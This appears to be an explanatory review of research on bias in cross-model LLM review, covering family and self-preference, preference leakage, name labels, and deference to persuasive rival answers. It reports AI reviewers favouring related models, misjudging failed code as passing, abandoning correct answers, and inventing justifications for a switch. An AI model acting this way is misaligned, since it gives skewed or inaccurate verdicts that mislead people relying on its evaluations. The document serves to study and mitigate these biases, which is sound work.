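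(s + e) − (−s/3 − e/3) = 4/3 × (s + e).

Comparing Qwen's reviewer with the other reviewers of Qwen's answers gives

(s + e) − (s − e/3) = 4/3 × e.

The strength of the answers cancels out here because all four reviewers judged the same ones. Qwen and Yi both have an e of 0.057, but s is 0.063 for Qwen and −0.060 for Yi. In the obvious test, Yi's weak answers therefore almost exactly offset its reviewer's bias.

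| Family | Support from its own reviewer | Average from other reviewers | Lead over other families | Lead over other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Differences of 0.001 are due to rounding. Both tests give an average bias of 0.067 across the four families (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084), so the obvious test gets the panel's overall bias right but attributes it to the wrong families.

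Good judgment can still look like bias when reviewers are compared. Suppose A and B are related models, and each approves the other's correct code while C, an unrelated model, wrongly objects. The test would count this as family preference. To check for this, Awuni and colleagues had people judge 400 pairs without knowing who wrote the answers. Two annotators agreed on 266 of them. When the analysis took these verdicts into account, the coefficient for the family effect rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. It should have fallen if related reviewers had merely been better at recognising good answers. But the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their verdicts are only a rough measure of quality.

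The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Across 72 variations of the analysis, the effect was always positive but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Leaving out Qwen's reviewer cut the main estimate to 0.037. The main estimate may be too low, because pairs were counted as ties when their verdict reversed with the order, so they couldn't show a preference. The effect on the remaining pairs was 0.211, but this isn't a corrected estimate, because Qwen's reviewer gave many more stable verdicts than Gemma's and so carries more weight.

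### What predictable text explains

Awuni and colleagues also tested how much of the bias arises because reviewers find related models' text more predictable. They added predictability to a regression that already controlled for the answers' quality, length and style. Being related raised the odds of support by about 35% before this addition and by about 12% after it. The regression coefficient for relatedness fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

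This kind of regression can't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because coefficients can change when a variable is added even if that variable isn't the cause. Similar training, for example, could make a reviewer both better at predicting a related model's answer and more likely to prefer it. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case the reviewer is partly rewarding quality. The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. A proper test would vary an answer's predictability without changing its quality.

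### Commercial models and coding tests

That experiment used open models from 2024 and requests with no answer key. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had included commercial models in their regression against human ratings, with a separate term for models from the same family. GPT and Claude reviewers overrated other models in their families. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra points to both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral reviewers did not favour their relatives. These results held when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from models in other families, so they don't depend on one group of raters' taste. They do vary with the models tested. *Who Judges Matters* found a small but significant preference for related models in Llama 3.1, which is newer than the Llama 3 models that Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested.

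Newer models show the effect even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 12 reviewers predicted whether programs would pass each of a set of hidden tests. The family ratio is

relatives' failed tests marked as passed / unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed,

with both counts taken as shares of the tests that failed, so 1 again means equal treatment. The researchers calculated the same ratio for medical conversations, using the majority verdict of five models in place of an answer key.

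| Reviewer | Code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 1.02 |

GPT-5's ratio of 11.91 makes its favouritism look larger than it is. Its predictions were right 97% of the time, so it rarely predicted a pass when any model's solution had failed a test. For example, if it missed 0.5% of unrelated models' failures and 6% of a relative's, the ratio would be 12, yet it would still catch 94% of the relative's failures. GPT-5 also had only one relative in the experiment, GPT-oss-120B.

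Strong models' failures may also be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio without any favouritism. To test this for self-review, the researchers grouped programs by how often all 12 reviewers had judged them correctly. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio for its own code fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 among the hardest programs, so difficulty may explain much of the overall ratio. GPT-5's ratio fell only from 20.15 to 13.74. The researchers didn't repeat this analysis for related models.

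Family preference varies with both the task and the model. The Claude reviewers were more lenient with related models on code but slightly stricter with them on medical conversations. Llama 4 Maverick was even stricter with related models on medical conversations.

### Models trained on the reviewer's output

Models from different companies can also be related, because developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and the new model picks up some of the older one's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the extra support a reviewer gives a model trained on text by the reviewer or a related model.

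In one experiment, three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 prompts. Copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were then trained on each teacher's answers. The resulting "students" with the same base model differed only in which teacher's answers they had learned from. The teachers then compared the students' answers to new questions.

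The leakage score shows how much more often a student wins with its own teacher as reviewer than its average with the two teachers:

(wins from own teacher − average wins from both) / average wins from both.

The researchers averaged this over the two students in a pair. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, that score would mean each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins and the other's student 38%.

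The score was similar or somewhat lower for Llama and Gemini's students, at 16.4% for Mistral and 21.9% for Qwen. For GPT-4o and Llama's students it was almost zero. Gemini was in every pair with a high score, so it may have been the most biased reviewer. Or GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly that neither could favour its own student over the other's. The score combines two reviewers' verdicts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

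The bias was weaker when the teacher and reviewer were less closely related. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, close relatives of the teachers, reviewed the same students, the score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%. Part of the drop to 2.8% may be because weaker reviewers guess more often, which pulls the score towards zero.

The three teachers, acting as reviewers, mostly didn't recognise their own students' answers. When asked whether their student had written an answer, they were right 41% to 53% of the time. A small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain clues to the teacher. A reviewer can apparently respond to such clues without being able to identify where the text came from.

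Preference leakage is hard to rule out because few companies publish what they trained on. One known case is Vicuna, which Li, Sun and colleagues class as a student of GPT-4. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard with GPT-4 as the reviewer than on one based on human votes. That difference is too small to prove much, but the Vicuna Team also relied on GPT-4's scores to claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

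### What a visible name changes

In the January 2026 ranking by Margalit and colleagues, better-known models received higher peer scores when names were visible than when they were hidden. Both runs used the same answers in shuffled order, so quality and position can't explain the difference. But the visible names were all correct, so the comparison doesn't show how a little-known model's answer would score under a famous name.

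*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT judged blog posts that the three models had written. The posts carried no label, the true label or a false one. The Claude label raised scores whichever model had written the post, and the Gemini label lowered them. False labels shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking, but moved quality ratings by at most 12 points. Reviewers seem to rely less on the name when they rate coherence or informativeness separately than when they only pick a favourite.

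Even a label that names no company can change a score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested this in August with ten recent models. To exclude writing style, they had each model choose 20 story ingredients, such as events or characters, from a list of 200 without writing the story. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, the eight models that made real distinctions between selections showed no overall self-preference, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and how strictly each model scored.

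For the second part, Chae and colleagues paired a reviewer's own selection with one by another model that the reviewer had scored about equally. They showed the reviewer each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the reviewer's own. Whether the reviewer had actually made the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points. The table shows how the labels changed six reviewers' scores compared with no label.

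| Reviewer | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

All ten reviewers scored selections higher when they were labelled "own" than when they were labelled "other", but for different reasons. Claude scored work labelled "own" generously, while GPT-5.5 scored work labelled "other" strictly.

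The effect was smaller and less consistent on research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale and raised novelty scores, but lowered feasibility scores. Neither task has right answers, so the result may not carry over to code or maths.

In cross-model review, a prompt that introduces every solution as another model's work could make most reviewers a little stricter. This should do little harm to a ranking, because it affects every model's solutions. It matters more when a reviewer decides whether a solution is good enough to accept, because the reviewer may then reject more solutions that are correct.

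### Whether reviewers are harsher on competitors

People who use several models often claim that a reviewer finds more faults when told that a competitor's model wrote the work. Some results from Saraf and colleagues fit this claim. Claude favoured its own posts by 13 points under true labels and marked them down by 28 points when they were labelled as Gemini's. ChatGPT also marked down posts labelled as Gemini's.

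Gemini, by contrast, was harsh on its own posts when they carried its name, and raised posts labelled Claude by up to 21 points. A reviewer that favoured its maker's models would not do this. Reputation better explains the behaviour of all three reviewers, which seem to have picked up the opinion that Claude writes well and Gemini doesn't. Claude's apparent favouritism may just reflect that opinion, which could easily form about a task like writing blog posts.

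The penalties that Chae and colleagues found don't show rivalry between companies either, because "another language model" could mean any company's model, including one related to the reviewer. So there is good evidence that labels change scores, but little that reviewers are harsher on competitors. The experiment with company names tested only three models from 2025, and today's models may have picked up different reputations.

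### Reviews on GitHub

Code review offers far more data than experiments do. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for traces of coding tools, such as a signature in the text or a vendor's account. They found 2.83 million pull requests by AI tools, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review.

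These counts mostly reflect how companies have set up their products. GitHub's Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot pull requests that had an AI review, while Claude Code reviewed only 10 of its own 2,052. This difference doesn't suggest that Copilot favours its own work more than Claude Code does.

For three of the four products with enough data, reviewers left more comments on their own product's code. One might expect fewer if they favoured it.

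| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, other products | Comments per pull request, same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

This isn't evidence that reviewers are stricter with their own product either. The two groups contained different pull requests, which may have differed in size, programming language and difficulty. Most of the gap came from a minority of same-product pull requests with very many comments. Comments may also be wrong or trivial, and nobody checked how many faults each pull request contained.

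CodeRabbit, a tool that only reviews code, labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring the code, compared with 10.5% for Copilot's. It had no pull requests of its own to favour, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that the gap may come from differences in the pull requests themselves.

One product can also run several models, and two products can run the same one, so a review by a "different" product may be a model reviewing its own code. To detect favouritism, researchers would need to know which models are reviewing, give them code with the same known faults, and vary who wrote it or who is named as its author.

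### What hiding names and mixing families repair

Hiding the models' names removes the effect of the label, as long as the prompt also avoids phrases such as "another model's answer". This is easy to do and has no obvious drawback, but it doesn't remove family preference or preference leakage, because the reviewer still reads the text.

Rewriting the answers reduces leakage in some tests. When Li, Sun and colleagues had a small Qwen model remove stylistic habits from the answers, the leakage score for the students of GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. But on pairs that people had judged, rewriting didn't reduce GPT-4's excess of errors in favour of its students, which was 17.8 points before and 18.7 after. Correcting the scores reduced the excess to 7.3 points, but this requires a separate set of examples for which the bias can be estimated.

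Mixing families also helps, because their biases can cancel out. If four families each supply one reviewer and all favour their own equally, every author from those families gets one favourable review and three less favourable ones, so none has an advantage. Some advantage remains if one family is more biased than another, as Gemma was compared with Llama, or if some authors have no related model on the panel and others have several.

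The rubric study tested a mixed panel on code. GPT-5 alone was 20 times as likely to pass a failed test for its own code as for code by unrelated models. With a majority vote of reviewers from five families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell to 4.2. Some of the remaining gap may be due to faults that every reviewer finds hard to see, which mixing families can't fix.

An organiser without an answer key can still check how much the choice of reviewers matters by removing one model family at a time from the reviewers and recalculating the results. When Awuni and colleagues did this, 2.2% to 13.4% of the pairwise outcomes changed, depending on which family was removed. A lead that disappears when one company's models stop reviewing is a weak basis for choosing a model. The check doesn't show which result is right, because the removed family may have contained the best reviewer.

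### Who runs the comparison

Even with an unbiased reviewer, someone with a stake in the result can skew it through the choice of tasks, the wording of prompts or by publishing only the run that came out well. For example, GPT-5.5 found many more bugs when Greptile's Caridad told it to write more comments, so a less careful test could have made the model look like a poor reviewer.

The choice of questions can also influence the result. In the ranking by Margalit and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's peer score was 0.41 points higher on its own questions than on the others, while Grok 4.1 Fast's was 0.47 points lower. Across all 12 models, the average advantage was only 0.04 points. Gemini may have written questions that were easy for all the models, but an organiser who used only one model's questions could not rule out that they suited that model.

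Commercial interests are common in this research. Three of the five people who produced that ranking worked for the company Caura.ai. Spiliopoulou and colleagues worked at Amazon Web Services, which was developing a product that uses models as reviewers. Neither fact shows the results are wrong, and both teams released their data and code.

Disclosing an interest helps readers see which of the organiser's choices to examine, but it doesn't change the scores. Readers can examine those choices only if the organiser also publishes the prompts, the solutions and every review, including reviews from runs left out of the headline result. Someone with no stake in the result can then change the questions or the reviewers and check whether the same model still wins.

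## Giving way to a persuasive rival answer

In the round with A, B and C, B had written a function that handled repeated numbers correctly, yet it approved C's, which didn't. Self-preference can't explain this, because B treated a rival's faulty function as equal to its own. B may have missed the bug, or it may have followed C's code line by line and accepted C's reading of the request.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) gives an example in which two models were asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Those numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11, which Qwen3-8B got right on its own. Llama 3.1 8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. When Qwen reviewed Llama's solution, it worked out the correct limit but then copied Llama's list and also answered 10.

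Deference means that a reviewer drops its own judgment because a rival asserts or argues for another answer, or because many rivals share that answer, rather than because anyone has shown it to be right. A revision is harmful if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and beneficial if it does the reverse.

### Learning, deference and instability

A reviewer that switches to a rival answer may be correcting a mistake. In an example from *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026), four copies of gpt-oss-120b reviewed proposed solutions to a counting puzzle, and every solution was wrong. Two reviewers noticed that the most popular answer, 1,024, included arrangements that the puzzle's rules forbid, and changed it to 902. In the next round the other two accepted the correction, and one explained that it removed 122 invalid arrangements, which readers can check against the rules.

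A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. On 1,040 of the questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer. In the control condition, it reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. In the second, it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third, it also saw their reasoning.

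In the control, 37% of the answers changed, so the researchers counted a switch as conformity only if the copy had kept its answer in the control but adopted another copy's answer after seeing the bare answers. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases in which the copy had kept its answer in the control, or 29.3%. Without the control, the rate would have looked much higher, because 46.9% of all answers changed when the copies saw the others' answers, and more than half of those had also changed in the control.

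The control separates instability from the influence of others, but not deference from learning. The third condition helps a little. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it saw only the others' answers but switched when it saw their reasoning. If good arguments had caused most of these switches, most should have ended on the right answer. Only 30% did, while 34% went from right to wrong and 36% from one wrong answer to another. Bad arguments clearly persuaded many copies, but this doesn't show that the copies ignored good arguments, because some had no right answer to switch to.

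A model's own explanation doesn't help tell the two apart. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested newer models on images, describes a model that gave up a correct answer after three peers contradicted it. The model justified its new answer by describing three holes that weren't in the picture, and reported 99% confidence both before and after the change. The study also measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when they weren't shown any peers' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 12.8% of items, while Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 almost never did. Without this control, GPT-5.6 Sol would look far more deferential than it is.

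### Misleading and correcting

If models gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, deferring to other models would do little harm. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested whether they do, using four small open models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six invented peers and answered again. In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one.

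| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with a mixed group, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 18.8. These increases aren't directly comparable, because unanimity added more votes for the wrong answer than for the right one. The right answer went from three votes to six, while the wrong answer went from at most one to six. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Its harmful revision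 rose by 91 points and its beneficial revision by only 43 because the mixed group had already corrected it so often.

Qu and colleagues mention two other possible reasons for the gap. The questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and the peers gave no explanations that could have helped it find its mistake.

Other experiments found the opposite. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models on MMLU, an older and easier set of exam questions. The models gave up 22.8% of their right answers when a group unanimously backed a wrong one, and corrected about 60% of their wrong answers when the group unanimously backed the right one. In the experiment with five copies of GPT-4o, beneficial switches were also more common than harmful ones (33.1% against 24.4%) when at least one other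 copy had the right answer. Those figures are adjusted for how many copies supported the first answer. So models aren't always easier to mislead than to correct, but all three experiments found a good deal of harmful revision.

### What makes a rival answer persuasive

In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, models gave up right answers more often when more peers were wrong. One wrong peer reversed 11.2% of right answers on MMLU, and four reversed 22.8%. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%. Including one peer with the right answer in an otherwise wrong group lowered the rate to 15.3% on MMLU and 54.9% on SimpleQA. Including a dissenter who gave a second wrong answer hardly helped.

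Adding a one-line reason made the four wrong peers slightly more persuasive on MMLU (24.9%), while expressing great certainty made them less persuasive (18.6%). A fuller argument has more effect. Hao and colleagues gave three models a fixed wrong answer from a single peer, with or without a plausible argument for it. The argument raised adoption from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. General text that didn't address the question raised adoption to 78.2% for GPT-4o but lowered it to 11.8% for DeepSeek. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o was known to give way, so these rates are far above those in ordinary use and the comparison is biased against GPT-4o.

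An explanation can sway a model more than the adviser's rank does. In Zhu, Pan and colleagues' *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its mistakes on clinical cases when the correct answer came from a medical student with an explanation, but only 36.4% when it came from a specialist without one. But invented explanations for wrong diagnoses also overturned about 30% of right decisions in the study, which tested Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 as well.

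Authority still has its own effect on whether a model gives way. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) attached different labels to the same wrong option and counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to it. The questions were in English and four Indian languages, and the models answered without reasoning at length. Overall, models switched 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed the option to a subject expert and 12.5% when the prompt attributed it to most people.

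| Model | Expert | Most people | Another AI assistant | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% |

The column for "another AI assistant" covers the case closest to cross-model review, and its rates are fairly low. Some of those switches may not be deference, because the study didn't measure how often models moved to the same option without a cue. The table also suggests that an organiser should never introduce a solution as the work of an expert or of the best model. A claimed record of success has a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that a doctor had been right in all nine previous cases, it adopted the doctor's differing answer 16.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% when they said nothing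 about the doctor's record.

Where the rival answer appears in the prompt also matters. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, October 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B with questions the model otherwise got wrong only about 1% of the time. A wrong claim without an argument raised the error rate most, to 21.7%, when it came right before the model's answer. A wrong claim with a false argument raised it most, to 67.2%, when it came before the question, compared with 40.4% when it came after the options. A rival solution in a review is nearly always an argument, so showing the reviewer the task first should be safer, although the evidence comes from only one model.

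### Which models give way

Hussain and Nielbo's study tested 23 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the steadiest model abandoned 1.8% of its right answers on MMLU, and the least steady abandoned 83.7%. A model's size had almost no connection with how often it gave way, but models that knew more of the answers gave way less. This link was much stronger across subjects, where the models' average accuracy in a subject had a correlation of −0.92 with the rate at which they gave way. Models mostly held firm where they could check the answer for themselves.

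A model that keeps its answers on one kind of question may give way on another. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave way the least on both multiple-choice sets, but it gave up 63.0% of its right answers on SimpleQA, where it had little to check a fact against.

Ni cites a test by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" made Qwen3.5-27B abandon 45% of its right answers but made Gemini 3.1 Pro abandon fewer than 1%. Results for small open models are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading model would do the same, and even leading models should be tested on the kind of task they will review.

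### When giving way pays

Suppose a reviewer and a rival disagree on 100 problems, and exactly one of them is right each time. The reviewer starts out right on 60. It gives way on 30% of those, losing 18 right answers, and on 40% of the other 40, gaining 16. It ends up right on 60 − 18 + 16 = 58 problems, two fewer than if it had never given way, even though it gave way at a higher rate when it was wrong.

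In general, let r be the share of disagreements in which the reviewer is right, h its rate of harmful revision and b its rate of beneficial revision. After reading the rival solution, it is right in a share

r(1 − h) + (1 − r)b.

This is greater than r only if (1 − r)b > rh, or

b/h > r/(1 − r).

With r = 0.6, giving way produces a net gain only if the reviewer is more than 1.5 times as likely to do it when it is wrong as when it is right. In the example it was only 1.33 times as likely. With h at 30%, b would have to be above 45%. If both models were wrong on some of the problems, b would have to be higher still, because switching from one wrong answer to another gains nothing.

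The same habits would help a weaker reviewer. If it started out right in only 30 of the 100 cases, it would lose 9 right answers, gain 28 and end up right in 49. But it would be right in 70 if it accepted all the rival's answers. So even if a reviewer's score improves, that doesn't show that the review was worth doing.

Zhang and Shrestha made this comparison with 48 pairs of open models on maths, code, exam and reasoning questions. Each model answered alone, then reviewed the other's full solution and either kept or corrected it. Only 9 of the 96 combinations of author and reviewer did better than the stronger model alone. When the stronger model reviewed, it gave up 9.8 of its own correct answers per 100 questions and gained about 5.7 from the author. Including a small gain on the remaining questions, it scored 3.1 points lower than it did alone.

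Two reviewers that are equally good on their own can differ greatly in how well they use a rival answer. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed answers drafted by Claude Haiku 5.5, 786 of which were right. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 wrong drafts but spoiled 122 right ones, which left 762 right answers, 41 fewer than it got alone. GPT-5.4 mini corrected 93 and spoiled only 66, which left 813, ten more than it got alone.

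Gains and losses can also cancel out. In the experiment with five copies of GPT-4o, the majority answer was right on 107 questions only when the copies saw one another's reasoning, and on another 107 only when each copy reconsidered alone. Both methods got 77.35% of the answers right, but sharing the reasoning used 57% more text.

### How self-preference and deference can both occur

A model that favors its own work in one setup can give way to a rival's answer in another. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) examined both tendencies in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They showed each copy of a model its own answer and a disagreeing copy's answer, then had it answer again, first with labels showing whose answer was whose and then without. They measured conformity as how often a model adopted the other answer, and obstinacy as how often it repeated its own.

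The researchers describe each model as having a stock of belief in every possible answer, to which each answer it reads adds some weight. This gives

conformity − obstinacy = (belief in the other answer − belief in own answer + w₂ − w₁) / total,

where w₂ is the weight of the peer's answer, w₁ is the weight of the model's own answer, and the total is all the belief after both have been added. Suppose a model has 6 units of belief in its own answer, 3 in the other and 1 in the rest. If both answers add 1 unit, it repeats its own with probability 7/12 and switches with probability 4/12. If the label "peer" makes the other answer count for 5 units, the probabilities become 7/16 and 8/16, so the model is now more likely to switch, although the arguments haven't changed. A model that favoured its own work would have a larger w₁.

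Removing the labels makes the two weights equal, so the change in the difference measures the labels' effect. For Qwen 2.5 32B on medical questions, the difference was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without. Labels pushed the model towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, and both exceptions involved Mistral 7B. For Qwen on the medical questions, removing the labels also had an unusually favorable effect on revision, reducing harmful revision by 64.3% but beneficial revision by only 14.9%.

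These results seem to contradict those of Chae and colleagues, whose reviewers gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, but the tasks were different. Chae and colleagues' models scored story ingredients, which can't be right or wrong, and weren't asked to answer anything again. Choi and colleagues' models had just had an answer contradicted. Showing models who wrote an answer can therefore lead them either to favour their own work or to give way to a rival's, and hiding authorship is a good precaution against both.

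An earlier answer in the conversation makes a model less likely to change its answer. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B got right only some of the time, a bare wrong claim overturned 27.6% of its right answers. When Ni put the model's own worked answer before the claim, that fell to 1.9%. When the model's first answer was wrong, a bare right claim corrected it 80.2% of the time, but only 23.3% of the time if the prompt showed that wrong answer again. The same correct working protected a right answer just as well when the prompt attributed it to another participant, so the model was probably sticking to the text it was shown rather than favoring its own work.

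A reviewer is therefore most likely to defer when it sees one or more rival solutions but not its own. When it can also see its own attempt, it defers less often but misses more of its own mistakes. In cross-model review, starting a new conversation keeps the reviewer from comparing the rival solution with its own attempt, but seeing that attempt could have helped it resist a wrong argument.

### Prompts that ask a model to stand firm

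Hussain and Nielbo tested whether prompts could reduce deference without also blocking corrections. They defined resistance as the share of right answers a model keeps when a unanimous group is wrong, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it changes when a unanimous group is right. On each of three tests, the results for five prompts that required an immediate answer and a baseline with no such prompt fell close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose. This pattern also held within almost every individual model.

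The strongest of these prompts, which asked the model to reflect, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. If the effects were the same with a single rival, the reviewer in the example with 100 disagreements would keep 4.7 more of its 60 right answers but miss 6.1 more corrections among the other 40. By the break-even condition, the prompt would improve accuracy overall only if the reviewer were right in more than 66% of disagreements.

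Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with small models. Asking them to reflect before giving a final answer cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the peers were wrong, but also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when all were right. The prompt made the models less likely to change their answers in both cases because it didn't help them tell wrong peers from right ones.

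### Committing before reading the rival

An organiser can ask the reviewer to solve the problem and commit to an answer before it judges the rival solution. Zhang and Shrestha tried this in four of their pairings, with the rival solution already in the prompt and an instruction not to use it yet. On problems that only the reviewer had solved correctly when the models worked alone, it kept its right answer 55% of the time, compared with 61% under the ordinary review prompt. The reviewer almost never abandoned a right answer once it had written it down, but because it had already read the rival solution, it often committed to that answer instead of the one it would have given alone.

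The model therefore has to commit in a separate call, before it receives the rival solution. The researchers also tested this by showing reviewers their own earlier answer beside the rival's, without saying whose was whose. When only the reviewer had been right, it ended up right 77% to 79% of the time, up from 42% after ordinary review. But when only the rival had been right, the figure fell from 86% to between 53% and 60%, because the reviewer often went back to its own mistake. Stronger reviewers scored one to two points above their unaided results, while weaker reviewers did worse than with ordinary review.

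Gozel's *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) also found that early commitment can make a judge hold on to its own mistake. This happened in only one of two repeated runs, on small programming tasks, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often. C would face the same risk, because if it first committed to the idea that repeated numbers count twice, it would have even more reason to reject A's and B's functions.

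A separate judge has no answer of its own to defend. Zhang and Shrestha gave two models' independent solutions to an outside model, in both orders, and had it choose between them. The chosen answers were right 4.1 percentage points more often than the stronger model's answers. Neither model revised its solution before the choice, so a persuasive mistake couldn't spread from one to the other.

### Checkable faults and tests

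One of Hussain and Nielbo's prompts told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. On MMLU, this raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7, so it was no better than the other prompts. The peers gave no reasons for their answers, however, so this didn't test whether a model can make good use of a specific objection. Models also accept specific but false arguments, so someone or something has to check that a named fault is real.

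Letting models reason before they answered was the only remedy that improved both resistance and receptivity. On mathematics, physics and other subjects where a model can work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend mostly on memory, it made no clear difference to either. Working through a problem gives a model evidence that doesn't come from its peers, but only if the model can do the work correctly. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up facts or using a tool would work more widely, but they didn't test this.

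Running code is such a check, but the programmer still has to decide what the right output is. If C wrote the test for the list 5, 5, 3, the expected output would be 5, and A's and B's correct functions would fail. The expected output should therefore come from the request, not from any of the solutions. Tests also have to cover the fault. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the reviewers could run code, and most still accepted the great majority of wrong programs.

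A reviewer's change of mind should count for little unless it comes with a test, a calculation or a line in the request that someone else can check. Without that evidence, the organiser can record the disagreement and leave both solutions as they are.

### Limits of the multiple-choice evidence

Most of these experiments used invented peers that agreed completely. In cross-model review, a reviewer usually reads solutions by models that worked separately and, in a careful setup, doesn't see the other reviews. The figures for one peer are therefore more relevant than those for four or six. When real models agree on a wrong answer, the reviewer may well have made the same mistake, in which case it has no right answer to give up.

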